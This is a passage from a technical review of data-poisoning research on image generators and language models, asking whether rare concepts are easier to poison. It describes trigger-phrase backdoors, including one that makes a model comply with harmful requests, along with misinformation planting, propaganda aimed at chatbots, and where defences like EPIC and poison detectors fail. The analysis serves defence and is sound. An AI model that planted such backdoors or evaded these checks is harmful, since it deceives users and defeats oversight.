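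Their main attack, Nightshade, is stronger. It slightly alters real pictures of the target concept so that a model processes them as pictures of something else, although a person sees nothing wrong with the picture or the caption. Fifty such images gave a success rate of 70% to 80%, and 200 gave more than 84%. Shan and colleagues proposed Nightshade as a way for artists and other rights holders to deter companies from training on their work without permission.

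In a test on 15 kinds of object that differ in frequency, the simple attack succeeded more often on the rarer ones. Success was only weakly correlated with how often the object's name appeared in captions, but strongly correlated with a count that included related concepts. This is a fixed-budget comparison, assuming that each object received the same number of poisoned images. The test covers few objects, which may differ in other ways, but the result agrees with the evidence from classifiers that similar examples can protect a target.

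The two counts can differ greatly. "Neon" and "anime" appear in about the same number of captions, but "neon" has about 26 times as many images once related concepts are included.

### How the poison needed grows with clean data

Shan and colleagues also varied the amount of clean data while attacking the same set of concepts, which is a better test of frequency than comparing different objects. They added clean images related to each concept to the training set and measured how many Nightshade images a 90% success rate required. The number required grew linearly with the amount of clean data and averaged 2% of it.

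Rarer concepts are therefore easier to spoil when the number of poisoned images is fixed. When the ratio of poisoned to clean images is fixed, the difference largely disappears, as it does for locally dependent learners, although the threshold here is about 0.02 instead of just above 1. The threshold may be somewhat higher for the rarest concepts. For a concept with 2,260 clean images, a ratio of 0.02 is about 45 poisoned images, but 50 were not quite enough for 90% success.

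The table applies the 2% figure to five words in LAION-Aesthetic. Nobody has tested the attack by training a model from scratch on a dataset this large, so the last column is an extrapolation from much smaller experiments.

| Word | Images with the word in the caption | Images including related concepts | 2% of those images |
|---|---|---|---|
| night | 1,320,000 | 10,140,000 | 203,000 |
| neon | 144,000 | 5,580,000 | 112,000 |
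| dragon | 294,000 | 624,000 | 12,500 |
| anime | 162,000 | 216,000 | 4,300 |
| alien | 52,000 | 72,000 | 1,400 |

These numbers are far above the 100 or so images usually associated with Nightshade. The difference arises because Shan and colleagues attacked the large models, including Stable Diffusion XL, during a later update on about 100,000 images rather than during their original training. The target concepts had averaged 986,000 clean images each in the original data, or about 0.16% of it. If the update had the same mix, it contained only about 160 clean images of each concept, so 100 poisoned ones were more than half as many. The experiment shows that a short update can overwrite a concept learned from a great many images, but not that 100 images would have stopped the model from learning the concept in the first place.

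After an attack with 500 poisoned images, further training on 200,000 randomly chosen clean images reduced the attack's success rate only to 84%. Few of those clean images would have shown the poisoned concept. This fits evidence from federated learning that errors last when later training contains little to correct them.

### Damage beyond the target

Poisoning one concept in an image generator also damages closely related ones, so an attack on "dog" can damage "husky". When Shan and colleagues attacked a concept in Stable Diffusion XL with 100 images, the attack succeeded on 85% of pictures of that concept and 76% of pictures of the concepts closest to it. It succeeded on 5% of pictures of unrelated concepts, which is no higher than a clean model's error rate. The greatest threat to a rare concept may therefore be an attack on a common one closely related to it, though Shan and colleagues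 did not break down the results for related concepts by frequency.

Many small attacks can also add up to general damage. The researchers poisoned 250 concepts in one model, using 100 images for each. A score for how well the model's pictures matched their prompts fell from 0.33 to 0.24; random noise scores 0.20. Pictures of things nobody had attacked, such as seashells, became noticeably worse.

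Shan and colleagues chose the 250 concepts at random from the nouns in the dataset, so most were probably rare, and attacking them caused a large loss in overall performance. However, the attacks used 25,000 images, about a fifth of the data used to update the model. The experiment did not test whether aiming the same number of images at a few very common concepts would have done more harm.

### The near-constant number of documents

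Linear growth with clean data seems to conflict with a widely reported result on language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using more text for the larger ones. They planted documents in which gibberish follows a trigger phrase, then checked whether the trained models wrote gibberish after the phrase.

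The attack worked on every size of model with 250 planted documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the share of poison needed fell by a factor of more than 20.

Larger models learn more from each example, which could have offset the greater dilution of poisoned documents in their training data. To separate the two effects, Souly and colleagues trained the two smallest models on half and twice the standard amount of text. The attack's strength still depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on the amount of clean text.

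But the additional clean text did not contradict the poison in any of these experiments, because the trigger was rare throughout and ordinary documents gave the model no examples of normal text following it. A locally dependent learner would behave the same way, since it ignores examples from other groups. The result shows that irrelevant clean data offers little protection. Souly and colleagues did not attack a common phrase, so their experiments do not compare rare targets with common ones.

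Their fine-tuning experiments have a similar feature. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made almost no difference. However, the extra examples were all harmless requests. The examples that contradicted the poison most directly were harmful requests without the trigger, which the model had to refuse, and each dataset contained exactly as many of these as poisoned examples.

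A common concept would differ because clean documents about it become more numerous as the dataset grows. If the concept makes up a constant share of web text, the largest model's training set contains about 22 times as many clean documents about it as the smallest model's. If the poison needed grows in proportion, as it did with Nightshade, the attacker would need about 22 times as many poisoned documents. An experiment could test this by adding different numbers of clean documents that contain the trigger.

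*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), a theoretical follow-up, includes experiments that mixed gibberish or French text into the training data at different rates and measured how well the models then predicted ordinary text. The results are evidence of how much general damage a given share of poison does, but the experiments did not compare rare and common targets.

### Medical misinformation

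False statements about a rare medical subject could do serious harm. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) planted medical misinformation in language models' training data. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of medical uses of AI, harmful answers became 4.8% more frequent when misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data. The models' scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

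Because 0.001% is a share of the whole dataset, that much misinformation could swamp an obscure drug or barely affect a common disease.

Alber and colleagues have the data to compare common and rare topics. They counted how often each medical concept appears in The Pile, a large public collection of training text, and marked which concepts they attacked and which they left alone as controls. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were the most frequent, and the names of particular medicines were among the rarest. But the 4.8% figure does not separate common concepts from rare ones, so it can't show which were harmed more. A simple way to find out would be to plot each attacked concept's increase in harmful answers against its frequency, accounting for any differences in how much poison each concept received.

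### False facts about famous and obscure subjects

In *Swallowing the Poison Pills*, Peng, Wu and Chen (2025) made the most direct comparison of obscure and well-known facts. They chose ten pairs of topics, each with one famous and one obscure member of the same field, such as the chip makers Nvidia and Lattice Semiconductor. They took accurate articles about each topic, changed a single detail, such as the year a company was founded, and fine-tuned language models on questions and answers based on the altered text.

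After 200 poisoned examples, the model's error rate on the changed detail had risen from its pre-attack level by 53.6 percentage points for the obscure topics and by 34.9 for the famous ones. The difference remained when the researchers mixed in 49 or 99 times as much clean text from Wikipedia. It is more striking because models usually know obscure subjects less well, so the error rate on those topics probably had less room to rise.

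This is a fixed-budget comparison. Peng and colleagues estimate that obscure topics need about 40% fewer poisoned examples for the same damage, so a famous topic needs about 1.7 times as many. But a famous topic may well have 100 times as many clean documents, in which case the same damage would require only about one-sixtieth of the obscure topic's ratio of poisoned to clean documents.

That calculation gives clean documents from the original training the same weight as the poison, which arrived later. Fine-tuning probably gives the later examples more influence. The extra Wikipedia text did not correct for this, because it was general text and few of its passages would have stated the altered facts correctly.

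Peng and colleagues suggest two explanations for the gap. A model may store a famous fact in several places, so damaging one copy leaves the others intact, or a famous subject may have more links to related subjects that help the model recall it. Some of their results fit the second explanation. When errors about Nvidia had risen by about 42 points, errors about its competitor AMD had risen by about 15. Errors about topics related to an obscure one had risen by less than 7.5 points, even when errors about the obscure topic itself had risen by about 65. Attacks on famous subjects therefore did more damage to related subjects, even though the famous subjects were harder to attack.

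Larger models also resisted poisoning better. On obscure topics, errors increased 63.6% more in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters than in models with 70 or 72 billion. In the classifier experiments by Gupta and colleagues, larger models were usually more vulnerable. The results may conflict because larger language models have usually learned a fact more firmly than smaller ones before fine-tuning begins, whereas the classifiers had not learned the task before they were trained on the false labels.

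The study's sample of ten pairs is small, and the researchers judged fame by Google searches and Wikipedia page views instead of counting training documents. They also counted every wrong answer, not only the planted one, so some of the errors may come from fine-tuning in general, which can make a model forget things. Training the same models on the same number of correct statements would show how many.

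### Evidence in the other direction

Other experiments suggest that common knowledge is easier to overwrite. In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) inserted single false statements into five language models. Some statements contradicted common sense (for example, that vaccines contain microchips), while others used rare technical terms (for example, that osteoblasts, the cells that build bone, impede myelination). The researchers tested three methods. ROME rewrites the parameters that hold a fact, and another method briefly fine-tunes a single layer of the model. In-context editing only adds the false statement to the prompt and leaves the model unchanged, so it has little bearing on poisoning.

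For the first two methods, the table gives the share of questions to which the altered models gave the false answer, averaged over the five models. The reworded questions use another name for the subject, such as "immunizations" for "vaccines".

| | Common sense, direct question | Technical, direct question | Common sense, reworded | Technical, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 74% | 65% | 50% | 16% |
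| Fine-tuning one layer | 60% | 51% | 49% | 32% |

The false technical statements were somewhat harder to plant than the false common-sense ones and carried over much less to other wordings. In one of the five models, however, fine-tuning planted technical claims more easily. Both methods in the table change a model more directly than data poisoning does, because the attacker works on the finished model.

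Chen and colleagues measured how often the model gave the planted answer, while Peng and colleagues measured how much accuracy fell. A model that already answers questions about osteoblasts poorly has little accuracy to lose, and it may also fail to apply a new claim about them to a differently worded question. The second problem is smaller for an obscure company, because the model can already handle questions about founding dates, and the poisoning only has to change the date.

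Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, instead fixed the ratio of false to true statements in each test. They further trained models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on statements about 52 facts, such as the fastest land animal. The models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time when 10% of the statements were false, 27% to 33% of the time when half were false, and over 55% of the time when at least 90% were false. With equal numbers of true and false statements, the models' earlier knowledge evidently still made true answers more likely.

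When each fact had the same exposure, the models' preferences shifted more on everyday facts than on specialised ones. This resembles the finding by Gupta and colleagues that larger groups were harmed more at a fixed ratio. But Churina and colleagues did not measure how often each fact appears in the original training data, and with only 52 items, a few unusual ones could produce the pattern. Answers to specialised questions may also be harder to change for other reasons, such as being numbers.

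Poisoning can also make models get famous facts wrong. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false statements about capital cities. After 1,000 statements per country, the models rated the false capital as more likely than the true one in 95.8% to 100% of direct tests. After 500, two of the smaller models still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. The study shows how much repetition could override some of the best-documented facts on the web, but every target was well known, so it gives no comparison with obscure facts.

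The result also depended on how the researchers questioned the model. They built a guessing game in which a fixed program used the model's yes-or-no answers to choose a capital from eight cards. With poisoned models, the program chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with models trained on the same number of true statements. Accuracy sometimes fell by more than this increase, including by 26.4 points in one model, because a mixture of true and false answers could lead the program to a third city. Direct questions may therefore overstate how often a model acts on a planted claim and miss other errors that the claim causes.

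Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had reported that 183 people faced legal action, 24 of them over deliberately lit fires, and Facebook posts misreported this as more than 180 arrests for arson. Of 36 answers from models trained on 100 passages from such posts, 15 stated that police had made arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions. The passages made up only 1.76% of the training text but presumably almost everything in it about the fires, so the rest could do little to contradict them, as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

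### Data voids and the Pravda network

Outside the laboratory, the counterparts of rare training examples are "data voids", which *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes as subjects on which searches return few results from legitimate sources. A propagandist who publishes 100 articles on such a subject may supply most of the available material, but the same 100 articles would be a small share of the coverage of a major election.

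The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The sites have few human readers, and the American Sunlight Project, a research group, argued in February 2025 that their intended audience was AI. Its researchers describe this tactic, which they call "LLM grooming", in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

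In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. According to The Decoder, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, on 15 false stories that the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, disputes the explanation. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions related to Kremlin narratives, from both Manchester and Bern. According to figures quoted by the University of Technology Sydney (2025), only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that such references reflect gaps in the available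 information rather than successful manipulation.

The figures of 33% and 5% are not directly comparable. NewsGuard chose stories because the network had spread them, and it tested more chatbots, months before Alyukov and colleagues did. Alyukov and colleagues included some of NewsGuard's questions, such as whether President Zelensky had banned the social network Truth Social. Two of these questions produced no references to Pravda sites, according to their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, possibly because fact-checkers had by then written about the claims. In an informal test published by the University of Technology Sydney, ChatGPT and Copilot rejected the same two claims and linked to fact-checkers' pages.

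An invented story starts in a data void because no reliable source reports on an event that did not happen. Lawfare describes how such stories can saturate fringe websites before AI systems collect and summarise them. A new falsehood resembles a backdoor trigger, which creates an artificial rare group whose examples all come from the attacker, but journalists can fill the void once they notice the story.

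The two explanations are compatible, since a network could deliberately target subjects that reliable sources neglect and succeed only there. Both imply that rare subjects are more vulnerable to a fixed amount of propaganda. But neither NewsGuard nor Alyukov and colleagues published the same number of false articles about well-covered and neglected subjects, so the audits can't measure the size of the effect. Alyukov and colleagues also describe their analysis as small.

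### Retrieved text and learned text

A chatbot that repeats a false claim may have learned it in training or found it through a web search, and only the first is data poisoning. When a chatbot links to a Pravda article, it has most likely retrieved the article while answering, and the article may not have been in its training data. The Alliance for Securing Democracy writes that the Pravda network's material enters the training data of major chatbots, but the fact that a chatbot repeats the network's claims is not enough to establish this. Asking the same questions with web search switched off would be a better test.

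Developers collect and filter web pages before training a model on them, so publishing millions of propaganda articles does not guarantee that many of them reach a training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines whether text that outsiders add to other people's websites survives this process.

A subject's rarity can help an attacker who targets either training data or search results, though for different reasons. False documents compete with all the true documents about the subject in training, but only for the few top results in a search. If a chatbot reads ten pages and only three reliable ones exist on a subject, false pages could take up the other seven. On a well-covered subject, the attacker would have to outrank established sources.

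*ADMIT* (2025) tested an attack on fact-checking systems that look up text before judging a claim. The attacker added one to five false passages to the collection the system searched. The attack worked best when the language model's own knowledge of the subject was weak or inconclusive, which is more often the case for rare subjects.

Kandpal and colleagues found that giving a model a relevant document reduced its dependence on how often a fact appeared in training, so retrieval can supply rare facts that the model never learned. But the model is also less able to recognise a false document about those rare subjects. A developer can correct the resulting error by removing the page from the search results, whereas a false claim learned in training can persist until further training overwrites it.

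## Whether defences protect common examples better than rare ones

Developers can try to remove poisoned examples before training a model, or limit how much the model learns from any one example. Many defences look for unusual examples, such as those the model fits badly or those that resemble few others. Correct examples from rare groups often look unusual for the same reasons, so these defences may discard them too. Some filters in federated learning, for example, discard honest participants with unusual data. A defence can therefore fail a rare group by missing the poison or by removing the group's correct examples.

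### Filters for high loss and distorted gradients

TRIM is a filter that trains a model, keeps the examples with the lowest loss, retrains on those and repeats until the selection stops changing. SEVER works in a similar way but removes examples whose gradients distort training.

High loss is an unreliable sign of poison when false labels outnumber correct ones in a group. Jagielski and colleagues show this with three artificial groups of 20 points each, adding 30 poisoned points to one of them. A logistic regression model learned the false label for that group, so the correct points had the higher loss. TRIM, a defence that filters out high-loss points, removed them and made the damage worse. In a group of 2,000, the same 30 false labels would have been a small minority and easier to spot. But with 1.5 poisoned points for every correct one, the filter could make the same mistake in a group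 of either size.

Jagielski and colleagues also tested both filters on badly damaged clusters of UTKFace photographs, training only the network's last layer. They gave the filters the exact number of poisoned examples, which a real developer would not know. The table gives target damage at α = 2, in percentage points.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 48 | 31 | 29 | 24 |
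| TRIM | −2 | 6 | 19 | 26 |
| SEVER | 17 | 17 | 18 | 18 |

TRIM cut the average damage from 33 points to 12, and SEVER cut it to about 18. Both also reduced average damage at α = 0.5 and α = 1. Damage rose in only two cases. With TRIM it rose from 24 points to 26, and with SEVER at α = 0.5 it rose from 12 to 13. The test set averaged about 60 photographs per cluster, so each rise amounts to roughly one photograph.

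These averages probably overstate how much the filters help, because the researchers chose the groups that did worst without a defence, and retraining alone would tend to improve those groups' results. The test also did not compare large groups with small ones.

Two filters designed for backdoors did worse. Activation clustering, which groups examples by the network's internal activity, found all the poison in one UTKFace attack but also removed 25.7% of the training set. Target damage fell only from 22 points to 19. Spectral signatures, which scores examples by how far they deviate from the main patterns in the network's features, removed 15% of the film reviews in another attack and found 13.3% of the poison, about as much as deleting the same number of reviews at random would have.

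### Removing isolated examples

Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) proposed a filter called EPIC in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*. EPIC looks for examples with unusual gradients. After some ordinary training, it picks a set of central examples in each class and assigns every other example to the central one with the most similar gradient. It then drops any central example that has no others assigned to it, and repeats this every few passes through the training data.

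EPIC works against gradient matching because the attacker starts from many different images and pushes each towards the target, so the effective poisoned images end up with gradients unlike those of their own class or of each other. On CIFAR-10, EPIC cut the attack's success rate from 45% to 1%. Overall accuracy fell from 94.95% to 90.26%, or about 470 more errors on 10,000 test images.

Yang and colleagues do not say which images account for those errors. An unpoisoned photograph that resembles no other could also have an isolated gradient, and Feldman and Zhang found that removing such photographs can reduce accuracy on the few test images like them. Yang and colleagues prove that training with EPIC will progress much as it would on the full data, provided that the dropped examples barely change the total gradient. A rare group contributes little to that total, so EPIC could drop the whole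 group and still meet that condition.

On unbalanced data, EPIC's published algorithm could remove whole classes, because it picks the same number of central examples from each. In a version of CIFAR-10 with 5,000 images in one class and 25 in each of the other nine, each class would be allotted about 52 central examples if these made up 10% of the data. All 25 images in a rare class would then become central examples with no others assigned to them, and EPIC would drop them all. Yang and colleagues tested only balanced datasets, where this problem does not arise. A developer could avoid it by making the number of central examples proportional to class size.

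EPIC may also miss the label flipping that Jagielski and colleagues used against groups. Those attacks add similar examples with the same false label, so the poisoned examples could have gradients similar enough that EPIC doesn't remove them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could defeat EPIC by producing clusters of effective poisoned examples, though they expect this to be difficult for the attacks they studied.

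### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single training example can change the outcome of training. The standard method, DP-SGD, shrinks large gradients to a maximum size S, a step called clipping, and adds random noise. For a batch of b examples with gradients gᵢ, the model learns from:

(1 ÷ b) × [Σᵢ gᵢ × min(1, S ÷ size of gᵢ) + noise]

Clipping each example's gradient to a maximum size S limits how hard any poisoned example can push the model in one step. Under the formal privacy guarantee, adding or removing one example can still multiply the probability of any outcome by up to e^ε, plus a tiny allowance, where ε is the privacy setting. This guarantee is weak at ε = 6.23, the setting used in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019). The factor there is about 508, which would allow one poisoned example to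 raise the probability of an error from 0.1% to about 51%.

In practice, DP-SGD often protects better than this. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, it cut the success rate of gradient matching from 45% to 2%, but accuracy fell from 94.95% to 80.71%. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) reports that DP-SGD forced an attacker with a single target to use more poisoned examples, but was relatively ineffective against a strong, though unrealistic, attack on overall accuracy.

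Clipping applies the same limit to examples with correct and false labels, so if two thirds of a group's labels are false, the false ones can still outweigh the correct ones. DP-SGD may therefore protect less against label flipping in a group than against an attack that relies on a few examples with unusually strong influence.

The harm that DP-SGD does to small groups is better documented. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov reduced the number of handwritten eights in MNIST from 5,851 to 500 but didn't change the other digits. The model recognised 97% of eights and 99% of twos when trained without DP-SGD, and 77% of eights and 98% of twos when trained with it. The 20-point loss on eights, with no attacker involved, is about the same as the average damage that label flipping at α = 2 did to the five worst-hit annotated groups in UTKFace.

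Clipping or noise alone lowered accuracy on eights only to 93%. A batch of 256 images contained two or three eights, and their gradients were large because the model had not yet learned them well. Clipping removed most of that signal, and the noise then obscured the rest. With only 50 eights, the model could not learn the digit at all under the privacy settings the researchers considered acceptable.

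Class size did not explain every drop in accuracy. In a set of wildlife photographs, DP-SGD harmed the smaller classes most overall, but the private model still recognised reptiles well even though they were fairly rare. When the researchers classified faces by age, accuracy dropped most in groups that the ordinary model already handled badly.

Newer theoretical work supports the same concern about unusual examples within a class. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* proves that, under certain assumptions, a simple two-layer network trained with DP-SGD has a significantly higher error on such examples than on the data as a whole. Clipping gradients slows the memorisation needed to classify these examples correctly, and the added noise disrupts it.

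Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that developers cannot compensate by repeating or overweighting rare examples without breaking the limit on influence that the privacy guarantee depends on. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) studies how to prevent the uneven loss of accuracy while keeping the guarantee. Neither the MNIST experiment nor the theory includes poisoning, so they show how the defence harms rare examples but not how much it protects them.

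### Voting over separate parts of the data

The voting defences described earlier train each model on a separate part of the data, so changing one label can change at most one vote, provided the split does not depend on the labels. If the correct answer leads by v votes, it will still win after fewer than v/2 label changes.

Suppose a developer splits a dataset at random into 50 parts. The vote counts in this table are invented, but the number of parts with no examples of a class is calculated from the size of that class.

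| | Class of 5,000 | Class of 100 | Class of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average images per part | 100 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Parts with no images of the class | 0 | about 7 | about 30 |
| Votes for the correct class | 46 | 30 | 20 |
| Votes for the closest rival | 4 | 15 | 12 |
| Label changes it is certain to survive | 20 | 7 | 3 |
| As a share of the class | 0.4% | 7% | 12% |

About 30 of the 50 models cannot vote for the class of 25 examples because they have never seen it. The guarantee for this class is much weaker than the common class's against a fixed number of changes, but 30 times stronger relative to class size. If those 30 models all voted for one common class, the answer would be wrong and the rare class would have no guarantee.

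*RPP* reports the certified accuracy of this kind of defence on CIFAR-10, with 50 parts and nine changed labels. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the vote gets right and is guaranteed to keep getting right after the changes. It was 56.2% on balanced data but 14.8% when one class had 200 times as many training images as each of the other nine.

The paper does not give results for each class, but the overall certified accuracy of 14.8% limits the possible values. Each class makes up a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test set, so the common class can contribute between 0 and 10 of the 14.8 percentage points. The average certified accuracy across the nine rare classes must therefore be between about 5% and 16%.

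The smaller training set may also have contributed to the fall. Removing images to create the imbalance shrank it from 50,000 images to 5,225, so each model had about 105 images instead of 1,000. Training on a balanced set of 5,225 images would show how much of the fall came from having less data.

### Detecting poison in unbalanced data

The detector proposed in *RPP* examines images one at a time. It first trains a preliminary model on the suspect data, then adds random noise to each image and measures how much the model's predicted probabilities change:

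Score = average over noisy copies of the largest change in any class's probability

A backdoor trigger usually keeps the prediction steady despite the noise, so the detector flags images with unusually low scores. It uses about 100 trusted clean images to set the threshold so that roughly 5% of clean images should fall below it.

The researchers compared it with 12 other detectors on CIFAR-10. The attacks relabelled images from rare classes as the common class, and every attack had a success rate above 90%. The table gives the share of poisoned images each detector found in one of these attacks, followed by the share of clean images it wrongly flagged.

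| | Balanced | 100:1 | 200:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 98% / 3% | 39% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Spectral signatures | 93% / 6% | 30% / 5% | 0% / 0% |
| SCALE-UP | 100% / 19% | 91% / 45% | 67% / 54% |
| IBD-PSC | 99% / 5% | 85% / 12% | 52% / 18% |
| RPP | 99% / 6% | 100% / 9% | 83% / 14% |

Many older detectors depend on statistics for a class or the whole dataset, which the common class dominates. The RPP detector was less affected by imbalance, but the average share of poison it found across ten attacks still fell from 95% in balanced data to 59% at an imbalance of 200:1. On ten classes from iNaturalist, a naturally unbalanced collection of wildlife photographs, it found 75% to 87% of the poison in six attacks and wrongly flagged 11% to 24% of clean images.

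One reason is that a model biased towards the common class also gives steady predictions for clean images, which makes the poisoned ones harder to distinguish. False alarms were also more frequent than expected, reaching 23% in one attack at 200:1, although the detector's theory limits them to about 6%. That limit assumes that clean images among the suspect ones behave like the trusted images. The preliminary model had trained on the suspect images but not the trusted ones, which may have made its predictions for the suspect images steadier.

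The overall false-alarm rate is a poor measure of false alarms in rare classes. At an imbalance of 200:1, the nine rare classes together make up about 4% of the training images, so a detector that wrongly flags 14% of clean images could be flagging every clean image from those classes. A set of 100 trusted images with the same imbalance would contain only about four from the nine rare classes combined, too few to set a threshold for any of them. The researchers acknowledge that unrepresentative trusted images could cause uneven false alarms, especially for underrepresented groups.

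### Checking accuracy group by group

A developer can also look for the damage from poisoning by using trusted examples to measure the model's accuracy on each group. This could reveal a collapse in one group's accuracy that barely changes overall accuracy. Jagielski and colleagues suggest this check as a way around their theorem, which covers only defences without human input.

They point out that this is difficult because someone must collect and annotate the examples carefully and know which groups an attacker might choose. A check by race and age would miss an attack on people wearing glasses. Rose and colleagues formed 4,338 groups by combining a few census features, and an attacker who uses clustering may choose a group that has no obvious name.

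Checking every possible group with only a few trusted examples of each produces false alarms. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on every group and the developer has ten trusted examples of each. The chance of the model getting six or fewer right in a given group is about 1.3%. If the developer checked 4,338 such groups, about 55 would score 60% or lower by chance. With 50 examples per group, a score that low would almost never happen by chance, but 50 trusted examples are hardest to find for the rarest groups.

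Low accuracy on a group does not prove an attack, because models often do badly on rare groups even without one, and the developer usually has no clean model for comparison. Collecting more correct examples of the group would help whether or not there was an attack.

Developers who don't know which groups to check could cluster the trusted examples by the model's internal features. On CIFAR-10, Jagielski and colleagues did far more damage to clusters formed using a separately trained network with the victim's architecture than to clusters formed using a different architecture, so the model's own clusters are a sensible place to check for damage. But clustering cannot reveal damage to a group that has no trusted examples.
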